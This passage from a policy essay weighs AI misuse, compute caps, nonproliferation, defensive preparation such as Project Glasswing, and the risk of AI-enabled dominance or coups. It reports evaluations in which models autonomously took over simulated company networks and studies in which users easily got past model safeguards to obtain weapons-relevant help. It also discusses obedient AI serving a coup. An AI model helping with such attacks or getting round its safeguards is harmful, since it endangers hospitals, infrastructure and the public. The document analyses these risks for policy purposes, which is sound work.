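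AI helped much more when the work stayed on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult questions and design problems relevant to biological weapons, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The groups were small, with ten people from non-scientific backgrounds and 47 from scientific or technical ones. The AI models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, which suggests that people with more practice using the models could get more help.

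The two results are compatible if lack of knowledge is only part of what stops an amateur. A model can tell a novice which reagent to add, but it is worse at teaching the novice to keep a cell culture free of contamination. This may change as people get used to working with AI or as laboratories automate more of the manual work. For now, governments therefore have reason to pay attention to laboratories and materials as well as models.

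Suppose a hundred people each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of making a dangerous pathogen without AI, so that on average one succeeds. If the laboratory estimate of AI's effect on a single task held for the whole project, AI would raise that average to 1.4, or to 2.6 at the top of the range. That is a serious increase when one success could kill millions of people, but most of the danger in the first case, and more than a third in the second, would exist without AI. The calculation also leaves out people who try only because AI makes success look possible. Hong and colleagues could not measure that effect, though they found that people with AI were more likely to start a task.

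### AI agents on undefended networks

A cyberattack involves no cell cultures, so a model can carry out much more of it alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

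AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of the same model finished in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably do was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, though AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more to test them on.

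These networks were small, and nobody was defending them. The models started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI cannot say whether it could break into well-defended ones. Sceptics also question whether the model is as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests.

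The cyber threat is therefore more immediate than the biological one, at least for a clinic or a town council with old software and no security staff. One such attack would usually kill far fewer people than a pandemic, and the victims can restore their systems afterwards. Many simultaneous attacks on hospitals or power companies would be much worse, and the ranges are too small to show how likely that is.

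A cap on training would come too late to prevent the capabilities AISI measured, because the models that have them exist. Some models not far behind them are already public. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed ones from four to seven months earlier. The MIRI draft leaves existing models in use, so a government that signed it because of cyberattacks would gain protection against the next generation of models but would still have to deal with the current one.

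### Whether misuse alone can justify a research ban

The MIRI draft's research ban rests on two premises, that a failure would be irreversible and that no test for danger is reliable. Both premises are weaker for misuse. Most attacks, even terrible ones, leave survivors who can investigate and tighten the rules, and developers can test an obedient model before they release it.

The ban would affect many people who have nothing to do with weapons. A more efficient training method makes a model cheaper for hospitals and terrorists alike, so the ban would have to cover both. It would also have to last as long as the capability remained dangerous, which might be decades. A drafter worried about pathogens could write a narrower clause, such as one that limited training on the most hazardous virology data without restricting general training methods.

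However, a ban adopted to prevent misuse would not have to be perfect, because an efficient method that one laboratory discovers in secret does no harm until it reaches someone who wants to do harm. An imperfect ban might still slow progress considerably. If the computation required fell threefold each year instead of sixtyfold, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would remain effective in the earlier example for about four years rather than one, and three more years without cheap help for bioterrorists could save many lives.

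The ban would be justified if AI let a large number of people cause a pandemic and no less drastic measure could stop them. Bostrom describes such a world, where destruction is easy, but the evidence so far falls well short of showing that we live in it. A factor of 1.4, or even 2.6, on a typical laboratory task justifies guarding models and materials more carefully, but not policing a whole field of research. However, that evidence comes from the models of mid-2025. If someone repeated the trial with current models and found that half the novices finished the core tasks, the case for a ban would be much stronger, and a government that had ruled one out on principle would have to reconsider.

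### Nonproliferation, and what it should control

Some people who take misuse very seriously want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists without stopping legitimate developers from training it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which states have long tried to keep from terrorists and small pariah states (the paper's "rogue actors"). Dan Hendrycks is a prominent AI safety researcher, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google.

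The nonproliferation plan would control chips, model weights and access to the models. Governments would treat advanced chips somewhat like enriched uranium, licensing sales and requiring owners to report every resale. The chips could also transmit their location and shut down if smuggled. Companies would protect their weights from terrorists and disloyal employees, make their public models refuse dangerous requests, and check the identity of customers who wanted fewer restrictions.

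In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner agrees that misuse could be catastrophic and that society is not ready for it, but she objects that nonproliferation aims to deny terrorists a fixed capability indefinitely. She asks the reader to imagine that a nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could at first watch mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She writes that AI that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming laptop within a couple of years. The controls would therefore become steadily more invasive and less effective.

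Hendrycks and colleagues point to a correlation of more than 95% between the computation used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that a group with few chips can't build the best models. But it doesn't refute Toner's argument, because the group needs only a model that is good enough for its purpose, and building one takes fewer chips each year.

Toner still supports short delays that give society time to prepare, and she thinks tracking chips may work for aims that concern only the most advanced systems. She concedes that her approach could fail if progress is very fast, and she excludes AI takeover from her argument. She suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation are at least as worried about takeover as about terrorism, but talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Their listeners then hear a proposal for permanent, intrusive controls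 against terrorism and find it unconvincing. A drafter who defended the whole MIRI treaty as a measure against misuse would have the same problem.

Her objection is strongest against controls on chips and weights, which have to keep a growing number of people away from something that is getting cheaper. It is much weaker against controls on the other things an attacker needs, such as DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check each sequence against known pathogens and refuse suspicious customers, whether the idea came from an AI model or a textbook, and however little the model cost to train. Toner includes this kind of screening among the defences she would strengthen. A skilled attacker may be able to avoid screening by making the DNA without ordering it, but that takes manual skill that most of the novices in the laboratory trial lacked.

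### Four rules on use

DNA screening is the only rule on use that would still work if every terrorist had a capable model. The other rules depend on someone controlling access to the model, and they are worth having as long as someone does.

Customer checks let a company treat users differently. Its model refuses by default to help with dangerous virology, but a virologist who proves her identity and her reason for needing help can have the restriction lifted. The company can close the account of anyone who keeps trying to get round the restriction. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some models have withstood tens of thousands of attempts to defeat their safeguards before one succeeded. But 89.6% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues said they had little difficulty getting information that could be useful for weapons, despite the safeguards. Safeguards can evidently be strong,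 but many were not in mid-2025, so a treaty would have to set a standard for them and require independent tests.

A deployment gate would supply those tests. Before a model's release, government experts, who may know classified details about weapons, would try to get dangerous help from it. If they succeeded, the company would have to fix the safeguards or withhold the model. Hendrycks and colleagues favour making such tests mandatory and holding companies legally liable when their models contribute to serious harm, but doubt that governments could keep a conventional licensing system up to date. The testers should not rely on novices alone, since Zhang and colleagues found that novices often get less help from a model than it can provide. They should also repeat the tests when people find better ways of using the model.

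Limits on use depend on weight security, because a thief can run a stolen model without any safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues would protect the weights against terrorists but not against the world's best spies. They argue that defending against those spies would take years and drive away the many foreign researchers at American companies. Their level of security is sensible for a government worried about misuse, but a government that feared a rival state would want stronger protection.

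These rules still let companies train the model and let doctors and vaccine researchers use it. Under a cap, the doctors and researchers would have to do without it unless officials granted an exception.

### Binding every state, and where the rules fail

Rules on use can be as global as a training cap. The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, forbids states to develop or stockpile biological weapons without restricting biology in general. Hendrycks and colleagues take it as a model for an agreement that nobody may publish the weights of an AI with the skills of an expert virologist. The convention is an encouraging precedent for getting states to agree, but much less so for getting them to comply, because it has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. An agreement on published weights would be easier to check, because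 other states could see when weights had been published.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state actors. The Council adopted it in 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds every member state, including any that would not have signed a treaty. It says all states "shall adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" for this purpose (quoted in Pan and Cheng, 2025). *Unleashing AI for Peace*, their paper, proposes that governments affirm that this duty extends to the ways AI could help such actors. The resolution doesn't mention AI, so this is a proposed reading rather than settled law. Even under that reading, the resolution would not cover cyberattacks on hospitals or power grids, so a treaty would need a separate clause for those.

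Published weights are the most serious weakness of rules on use. Pan and Cheng point out that when people can run a powerful model on their own hardware, nobody can detect misuse, enforce safeguards or verify what the model is for. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Stronger safeguards might not have made much difference after publication. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports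 that safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

Pan and Cheng propose a global tax on developers that would rise with a model's potential to help make weapons. Developers could reduce the tax by adding safeguards or restricting access. This might discourage a company from publishing a model that was slightly too helpful for making weapons. But if a model could help a novice cause a pandemic, no plausible tax would cover the damage, and forbidding publication would be safer.

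Such a ban would weaken over time, as a cap does. At present, governments would have to watch only a few developers. As training gets cheaper, more companies and universities will be able to produce a model of the forbidden kind, and sooner or later one of them will publish it. The table also applies here and suggests that a ban on publication would gain roughly as much time as a cap. The ban costs much less, because the leading companies could keep the model and sell supervised access to it. A cap would also protect against theft and against employees who leak the weights on purpose. If companies cannot secure their weights, that is a good reason for a temporary cap on models that fail the tests, until security improves.

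The other weakness is that a state may pass the right laws and not enforce them. A cap has an advantage here because few states have the chips to train a frontier model, while almost any state could harbour a company that runs a downloaded model for paying criminals or sells DNA without checking the orders. A ban on publication requires the cooperation of the same few states as a cap, at least for some years. DNA screening requires the cooperation of nearly all states, and those that take part will have to stop their own laboratories from buying DNA elsewhere and help poorer governments set up the checks.

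## Whether faster defence removes the need for a limit

A cap on training or a ban on publishing weights only delays the day when a dangerous capability becomes cheap, and many optimists would rather prepare for that day. If hospitals have repaired their software and public buildings have clean air before criminals get a capable model, the model will do much less harm, and a government worried about misuse may not need to limit research.

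### The case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out a version of this view in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that delaying technology does great harm, though he thinks AI deserves unusual care. He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people more than they harm them, especially those that do not give more power to a central authority.

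In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) imagines a virus spreading in 2042. Most buildings filter their air, people carry pocket devices that detect the virus, and any modern hospital can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device warns them and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends within two months.

An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient would normally infect three people, filters that halve transmission and masks that remove 40% of the rest would cut that number to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Filters and masks work against any airborne virus, whether or not an AI model helped somebody make it.

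Toner's version focuses on timing. Her adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying open versions, and forecasters can start it sooner by warning earlier. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer for AI help with known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help.

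*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the preparations into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For a hospital facing cyberattacks, these might be prosecuting a criminal gang, repairing a server and keeping backups.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare this kind of resilience with "extraordinary" government intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts people because of a harm that has not yet happened, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal government process, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features it has, the stronger the justification it needs.

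A compute cap would restrict companies before any disaster, even though most of them would not want to hurt anyone. A treaty cap that a legislature ratified after public debate would go through normal government, so it would be less extraordinary than the same cap imposed by decree, but it would still need a good justification.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of successful adaptation is automated bug-finding. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until it breaks, and a symbolic execution engine calculates which inputs would reach each part of the code. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download them, including attackers, but software companies had better access to their own systems, and the tools became a routine part of defence.

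The example is encouraging, but a fuzzer typically finds only the place where a program breaks, and a skilled person then has to turn the flaw into a working attack. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers claim that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. If they are right, defenders can no longer rely on a shortage of skilled attackers.

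Kapoor and Narayanan expect a difficult transition. They write that attackers had the advantage for a time when computer worms first spread across the internet, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be in real danger again. They accept that restricting access to the most advanced models might help in the short run but, like Toner, they object to relying on restrictions, which they think would gain a few months at most.

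They also point out that restrictions can hurt defenders. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations rolled these restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking. An AI model that finds flaws in software is similar, since the software's owner needs it at least as much as an attacker does.

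### Subtracting the buffer from the time defenders need

Suppose defenders need *D* months to prepare for a capability and the buffer lasts *L* months. If *D* is no greater than *L*, they will be ready in time and there is no case for a delay. Otherwise, attackers will have the advantage for *D* − *L* months, and a delay of that length is worth considering.

For cyberattacks, the buffer is short: the four to seven months by which open-weight models trailed closed ones in AISI's tests.

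Existing deadlines give a rough idea of *D* for software. By convention, researchers who find a flaw keep it secret for 90 days or, if the developer releases a patch sooner, for about 45 days after the patch so that users can install it (Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026)). If the developer takes nearly all of the 90 days and users take the next 45, the repair takes about four and a half months. For serious flaws that it reports from January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for the patch and another 30 before it publishes full technical details, a total of two months (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026)).

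Anthropic accepts that operators of critical infrastructure cannot always meet the new deadlines. In those cases, it will agree a timetable with the supplier. The table allows one year for such systems, two years to stockpile protective equipment and five years to build factories that can quickly make a new vaccine. These three figures are assumptions, as is applying the cyber buffer to biology.

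| Defence | Months needed (*D*) | Shortfall with a 4-month buffer | Shortfall with a 7-month buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a serious flaw on Anthropic's 2027 timetable | 2 | None | None |
| Repairing a serious flaw on the older timetable | 4.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Updating power stations and hospitals (assumed) | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Stockpiling protective equipment (assumed) | 24 | 20 | 17 |
| Building factories for rapid vaccines (assumed) | 60 | 56 | 53 |

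The shortfall ranges from nothing to more than four years, so it is too simple to say either that defence will keep up or that it will be too late. But every shortfall in the table ends, so a government that wanted a permanent cap would have to show that some attack will never have an adequate defence.

The time defenders actually have may differ from the measured lag. They have less if they need the new model to find out what to repair and get access to it late. They have more if attackers also need time to prepare. A gang can use a downloaded model the same day, but a would-be bioterrorist still has to equip a laboratory and learn to work in it. Few of the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial managed the core tasks in eight weeks, even with everything provided.

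### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use a buffer. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries to join Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The Chinese company Zhipu AI had one in about three months. By early September, it had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*).

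The first partners therefore had about five months with the model before an open equivalent appeared, and those invited in June had at most three. In October, Anthropic opened a wider programme to security teams at businesses, universities and public bodies, and to maintainers of open-source software. Defenders who qualified only then got access after the open equivalent had appeared, though in the meantime they could have used weaker models and installed the partners' patches.

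The October programme gives users different levels of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted simulated multi-stage attacks. With an ordinary customer's access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the access Anthropic gives approved security testers, the model completed 34 of them. A company can evidently give defenders a powerful tool without giving it to everyone, as long as it keeps the model's weights private.

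The partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that the figures come from only 33 organisations and that developers had released more than 9,300 patches by October. One patch can repair several flaws, so the share repaired is uncertain, but it was probably small.

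Organisations had the most success fixing their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). Both could assign paid staff to the work and did not have to persuade anyone else to do it.

Open-source software did much worse. Much of the internet depends on it, but volunteers often maintain it. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. The security commentator Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details (Schneier (2026),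 in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

By one of Anthropic's counts, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws it had reported, which left about seven in eight open. A later article by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), reports a much lower rate, with only 217 fixes listed in Anthropic's public ledger out of 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair, because most of the findings were candidates that no outside expert had reviewed. Reviewers had confirmed 6,009 of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

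Many of the open flaws may not matter much. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them as serious, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a related scanning service.

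Attackers have so far exploited few of the flaws found with AI. VulnCheck checked 1,061 of them and found that attackers had used 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general (Pixee's *The Week the Defenders Bet on Time*). Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by 6 October. This is somewhat reassuring, but the model's weights had been public for little more than a month, and attackers seldom reveal which model they used.

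A longer buffer alone would have helped Glasswing little. Anthropic's count of patched open-source flaws rose from 421 around the start of September to 629 in November. At that pace, maintainers would need about four years to fix the remaining 4,500 or so, even if Anthropic reported no more. It was reporting new flaws much faster than they could fix them. The count probably misses some patches, and maintainers may sensibly ignore trivial flaws. Still, when reports arrive faster than repairs, *D* grows every month, and a delay achieves little unless somebody also pays for more people to do the repairs.

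### Whether attack keeps the advantage

Researchers at MIRI reply to the optimists that some technologies favour the attacker, and that even if defence wins eventually, it may lose first. Both claims are reasonable in general, but how strongly they support a limit depends on the kind of attack.

There are good reasons to expect software defenders to win eventually. A program contains a finite number of flaws, and a developer can send one repair to millions of users at almost no cost. A model that finds flaws can also check new code before release, which leaves less for an attacker with the same model to find. Internet security went badly at first, then improved in roughly this way.

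Defenders might again start at a disadvantage. Anthropic finds that researchers are increasingly discovering the same flaws independently, because if one model can find a bug, another is likely to find it too, so it is shortening its disclosure deadlines. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026) reports that Google's Project Zero, another team that looks for flaws, will cut its own deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. A shorter deadline puts pressure on slow developers, but if they miss it, attackers learn about a flaw that nobody has fixed.

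AI can also write patches, which should reduce *D*, but the patches need checking. Pixee, a security software company, cites research by Checkmarx, another security company, in which 65–75% of the working patches written by leading AI agents brought back flaws that developers had already fixed. Both companies profit from worry about such flaws, so the figure needs independent confirmation. If it is roughly right, human reviewers will remain a bottleneck for some time.

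MIRI's answer therefore has some merit for software, but only for a limited period and mainly for organisations that update slowly. A well-staffed browser company may need no extra time, while a water utility with 20-year-old control systems may need a year.

Biology favours the attacker more, because vaccinating people takes longer than sending out a software patch. While the disease spreads, scientists have to identify the pathogen and develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make enough of it, and nurses have to inject it. An attacker may also choose a pathogen that existing vaccines do not cover. Toner therefore recommends vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiles of protective equipment, and better disease monitoring.

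If defences are several years behind, a delay of a few months would help little. A government would also struggle to maintain a delay of several years, because the cost of training an equally capable model would keep falling. It would do better to start with defences that take less time, such as screening DNA orders, and use the time they gain to build the slower ones.

Defences lag behind threats for longer in biology than in software, but so far there is weaker evidence that AI creates the danger in biology. If a new trial found that AI made novices much more successful in the laboratory, the case for delaying the release of such models would be stronger for biology than for software, because the possible harm is much worse.

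*D* also depends on politics. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that the US federal government is not good at these things. A government that never buys the masks will never be ready, however long it delays the model. Its own inaction should not justify continuing to restrict other people's research.

### Buterin's fallback, and a narrower delay

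Buterin accepts that defence might not be ready in time. An objection to his 2023 essay that he found especially compelling was that human-level AI might be only three years away, and superintelligence three years after that. If so, accelerating good technologies would not be enough, and governments would also have to slow dangerous ones.

He would prefer to start with legal liability, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI takes over, which would encourage them to secure that equipment. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Consumer computers would be unaffected.

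The pause is a large concession because it would stop most of the world's AI computing, but it is a poor argument for a permanent cap. Buterin calls both liability and the pause "only temporary stopgaps", because something that requires a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. He would use the pause if a nearly superintelligent AI started acting in ways that risked catastrophe. That is mainly a fear about controlling the AI, and his proposal does not include switching off data centres to stop a terrorist.

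A pause of this kind would also be badly suited to the cyber problem. Defenders need computing power to look for flaws and test repairs, so cutting it by 90% or more would interrupt their work while they were trying to catch up.

A cap on training delays the first dangerous model, but it also delays software defenders, who need such a model to learn which flaws it can find. If the cap delays the frontier model and its open equivalent by a year each, defenders have the same amount of time between the two as before. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling, Anthropic would have needed special permission to train Mythos Preview, and without that model there would have been no Project Glasswing. This objection is weaker for biology, because a health ministry can buy masks and air filters without waiting for an AI model.

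A delay in publishing weights lengthens the buffer, because the developer can give vetted defenders access in the meantime. If the United States and China had agreed that nobody would publish the weights of a model like Mythos Preview until twelve months after the first such model appeared, Zhipu could still have trained GLM-5.3 and sold supervised access, but it would have had to keep the weights private until April 2027. Power companies and hospitals would have had about seven more months to prepare. An American law alone would not have achieved this, since Zhipu is a Chinese company.

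The delay would force defenders who do not qualify for supervised access, or do not trust a foreign company with their code, to wait for the open model, and researchers would lose the chance to study it. These drawbacks are easier to accept if the rule applies only to models that testing shows to have the dangerous capability, and if it names the defences that the extra time is for. The rule should also expire on a fixed date unless governments show progress on those defences and explain why they need longer.

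Toner is close to this position, saying her view is not very different from that of people who would delay open releases by a year or two. She recognises that the strategy might not cope if several new threats arrived at once. If that happened, the argument for slowing development itself would be stronger, but only until defenders had caught up.

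## If the worry is dominance: limiting capability or limiting the gap

Vaccines and software patches protect people against criminals but are little help against a government or company whose AI is far better than everybody else's. Better alignment does not help either, because an aligned system serves whoever controls it. Kokotajlo points out that a president could hardly use nuclear weapons to make himself dictator, since they are of little use in a political struggle at home. Obedient AI, however, could watch his opponents, run his propaganda and replace the officials who refused to cooperate.

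People who worry about dominance may fear any of three outcomes. One state could gain power over all the others. One company could gain power over everyone, including the government that regulates it. Or a small group, such as a head of government and a few loyal officials, could take over its own country. The difference matters to a drafter because a treaty is an agreement between governments. Governments can use it to restrain each other and their companies, but a head of government planning a coup would be one of the people in charge of enforcing it.

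### From a lead abroad to power at home

In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to human-level AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of such a race assume that the first state with a superintelligence could defeat any other, even one with nuclear weapons, and that democracy will be safer if that state is the United States.

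Katzke and Futerman grant the military assumption and ask who would control the system. Control would probably rest with one company, one project leader or one part of the national security establishment. If the system could overcome China's armed forces, those few people could also use it against the rest of the United States, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A race would make matters worse, because the winners would have built the system quickly, in secret and without consulting the public.

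An obedient system would take part in a coup if told to, so Katzke and Futerman would want a superintelligence to put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. A developer could build such a system on purpose, and it would then be aligned with the developer's intentions, though not with those of every operator. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would be enough, and write that if nothing could limit such power effectively, the best case might be "enlightened despotism".

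If winning is this dangerous, both governments should prefer that nobody races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with a game in which each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so inspections would not have to be perfect.

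The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on giving winning alone a value of 2. Katzke and Futerman set it that low because they expect a race to bring a risk of war, of losing control of the AI and of despotism at home. If AI is obedient, the risk of losing control disappears and winning alone is worth more. If it were worth 9 points, a state would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

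The person who decides may also value the outcomes differently from the country as a whole. A coup is a disaster for citizens but not for the people who carry it out, so a president who expected to command the system might prefer to win. The argument is most persuasive to legislators, generals and voters, who could lose their power whichever country won.

Katzke and Futerman envisage a treaty that would cover projects to build superintelligence and leave most AI alone. According to research they cite, arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Inspecting all AI would have this problem, since armies and civilians use similar systems. Inspectors could more easily recognise a superintelligence project, at least while it needed an enormous data centre, and a government could keep its military AI in other buildings. Such a treaty is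 more practical than a limit on all AI, but a state could still gain a large advantage by using ordinary AI more widely than its rivals.

### What an equal cap does to an unequal race

Katzke and Futerman stress that advantage is relative. Even a mediocre model may let a state dominate neighbours that have none, but if the neighbours have the same model, it may not dominate them however good the model is. A cap limits how good the best model can be, so its effect on the gap between states depends on what causes that gap.

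A cap works well against a lead that compounds. Suppose one company is six months ahead of another, and AI systems that can do AI research speed up progress tenfold. The leader gets those systems six months before its rival and in that time makes progress that would once have taken five years. When the rival starts to accelerate, the gap has grown from six months' work to five years'. If a treaty instead stops both companies just below the level at which AI can do the research, the rival catches up in six months.

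A limit on pace would also prevent the runaway lead. If automated research could go no faster than human research, the companies would stay six months apart. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive military advantage would require a sudden leap, because other states could keep up with gradual progress or interfere in time. If they are right, a government that fears domination by another state needs to prevent leaps but not to stop progress at any particular level. But a limit on pace is harder to check than a ceiling, because inspectors would have to judge how fast a company's research was going as well as how large its training runs were.

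A cap preserves the leader's advantage if the leader is already above it. Under the MIRI draft, a company that trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP before the treaty could keep selling it, while a newcomer could use only a tenth as much compute, and the research ban would make it hard to catch up through better methods. Newcomers could use the older open-weight models but could not match the best private ones. Chinese developers are now several months behind and can catch up with more work, but under the cap their lag might last as long as the treaty.

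An equal ceiling on training also does not limit how many copies of a model each side runs. By The Korea Times' figures for computing capacity, the United States could run about five times as many copies of the same model as China. If the copies were working as hackers, engineers or intelligence analysts, their number might matter as much as the model's quality. The MIRI draft would not redistribute chips. Closing this gap would require limiting how many chips each country could hold.

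The two governments would therefore gain and lose different things. Scher and colleagues expect the United States to give up a lead, but this is mostly the lead it hoped to gain later, since it would keep the models and chips it already has. Astral Codex Ten argues that China is losing the race and would benefit from "an enforced tie". If the tie applied only to training, China would still have only a fifth as many chips as the United States.

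### When one economy grows faster

Two countries with the same models and number of chips may still become unequal in power. Astral Codex Ten gives an example set in the 2030s of Plan A, when AI makes economies grow extremely fast. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would be nine times as large as the Chinese one after ten years, and the United States "could easily crush its rival".

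The example assumes that the two economies start out equal. One grows by a factor of 2.5 each year and the other, China's, by a factor of 2, so the ratio between them reaches about 9.3 after ten years. A growth rate that is 50% higher matters much less when growth is ordinary. A country that grows by 3% a year ends up only about 10% larger after ten years than one that grows by 2%. In the example, China's economy would have grown about a thousandfold, so its people might be extremely rich and still unable to defend themselves.

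A cap on AI capability would not stop one country's economy from outgrowing another's, because one country might build factories faster or have laws that allow more robots. Plan A would confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. Monitoring would let China see that it was falling behind, but only a limit on growth would prevent that. In the scenario, countries also agree that their economies will at most double each year. If both economies grew at that limit, the ratio between them would not change, so a cap on growth can preserve an existing lead, as a cap on training can.

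The gap would grow gradually, reaching about two to one after three years. The weaker state would have time to respond, though it might respond by attacking.

### Rules that act on the gap

The table compares an equal cap with four other rules.

| Rule | One state over others | One company over everyone | A small group over its own country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cap on training | Prevents a runaway lead but can freeze an existing one | Prevents a runaway lead but protects established companies | Keeps stronger tools from the group but leaves it the existing ones |
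| Limit on the pace of automated research | Prevents a runaway lead | Prevents a runaway lead | Gives courts and legislatures time to adapt |
| Deliberate diffusion | Narrows the gap | Gives customers and governments other suppliers | Helps if the group's opponents can use the AI too |
| Joint project | Removes the gap between partners but widens it for everyone else | Puts a public monopoly in place of a private one | Depends on who may give the system orders |
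| Domestic checks | Little effect | Help if the law can reach the company | Main protection, where the government accepts them |

Diffusion means helping others catch up with the leader. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries as one of Plan A's methods. Most of that spread would come from the plan's openness and its capability ceiling. Anyone could use the resulting models. Other countries that followed the rules would also get data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth from AI.

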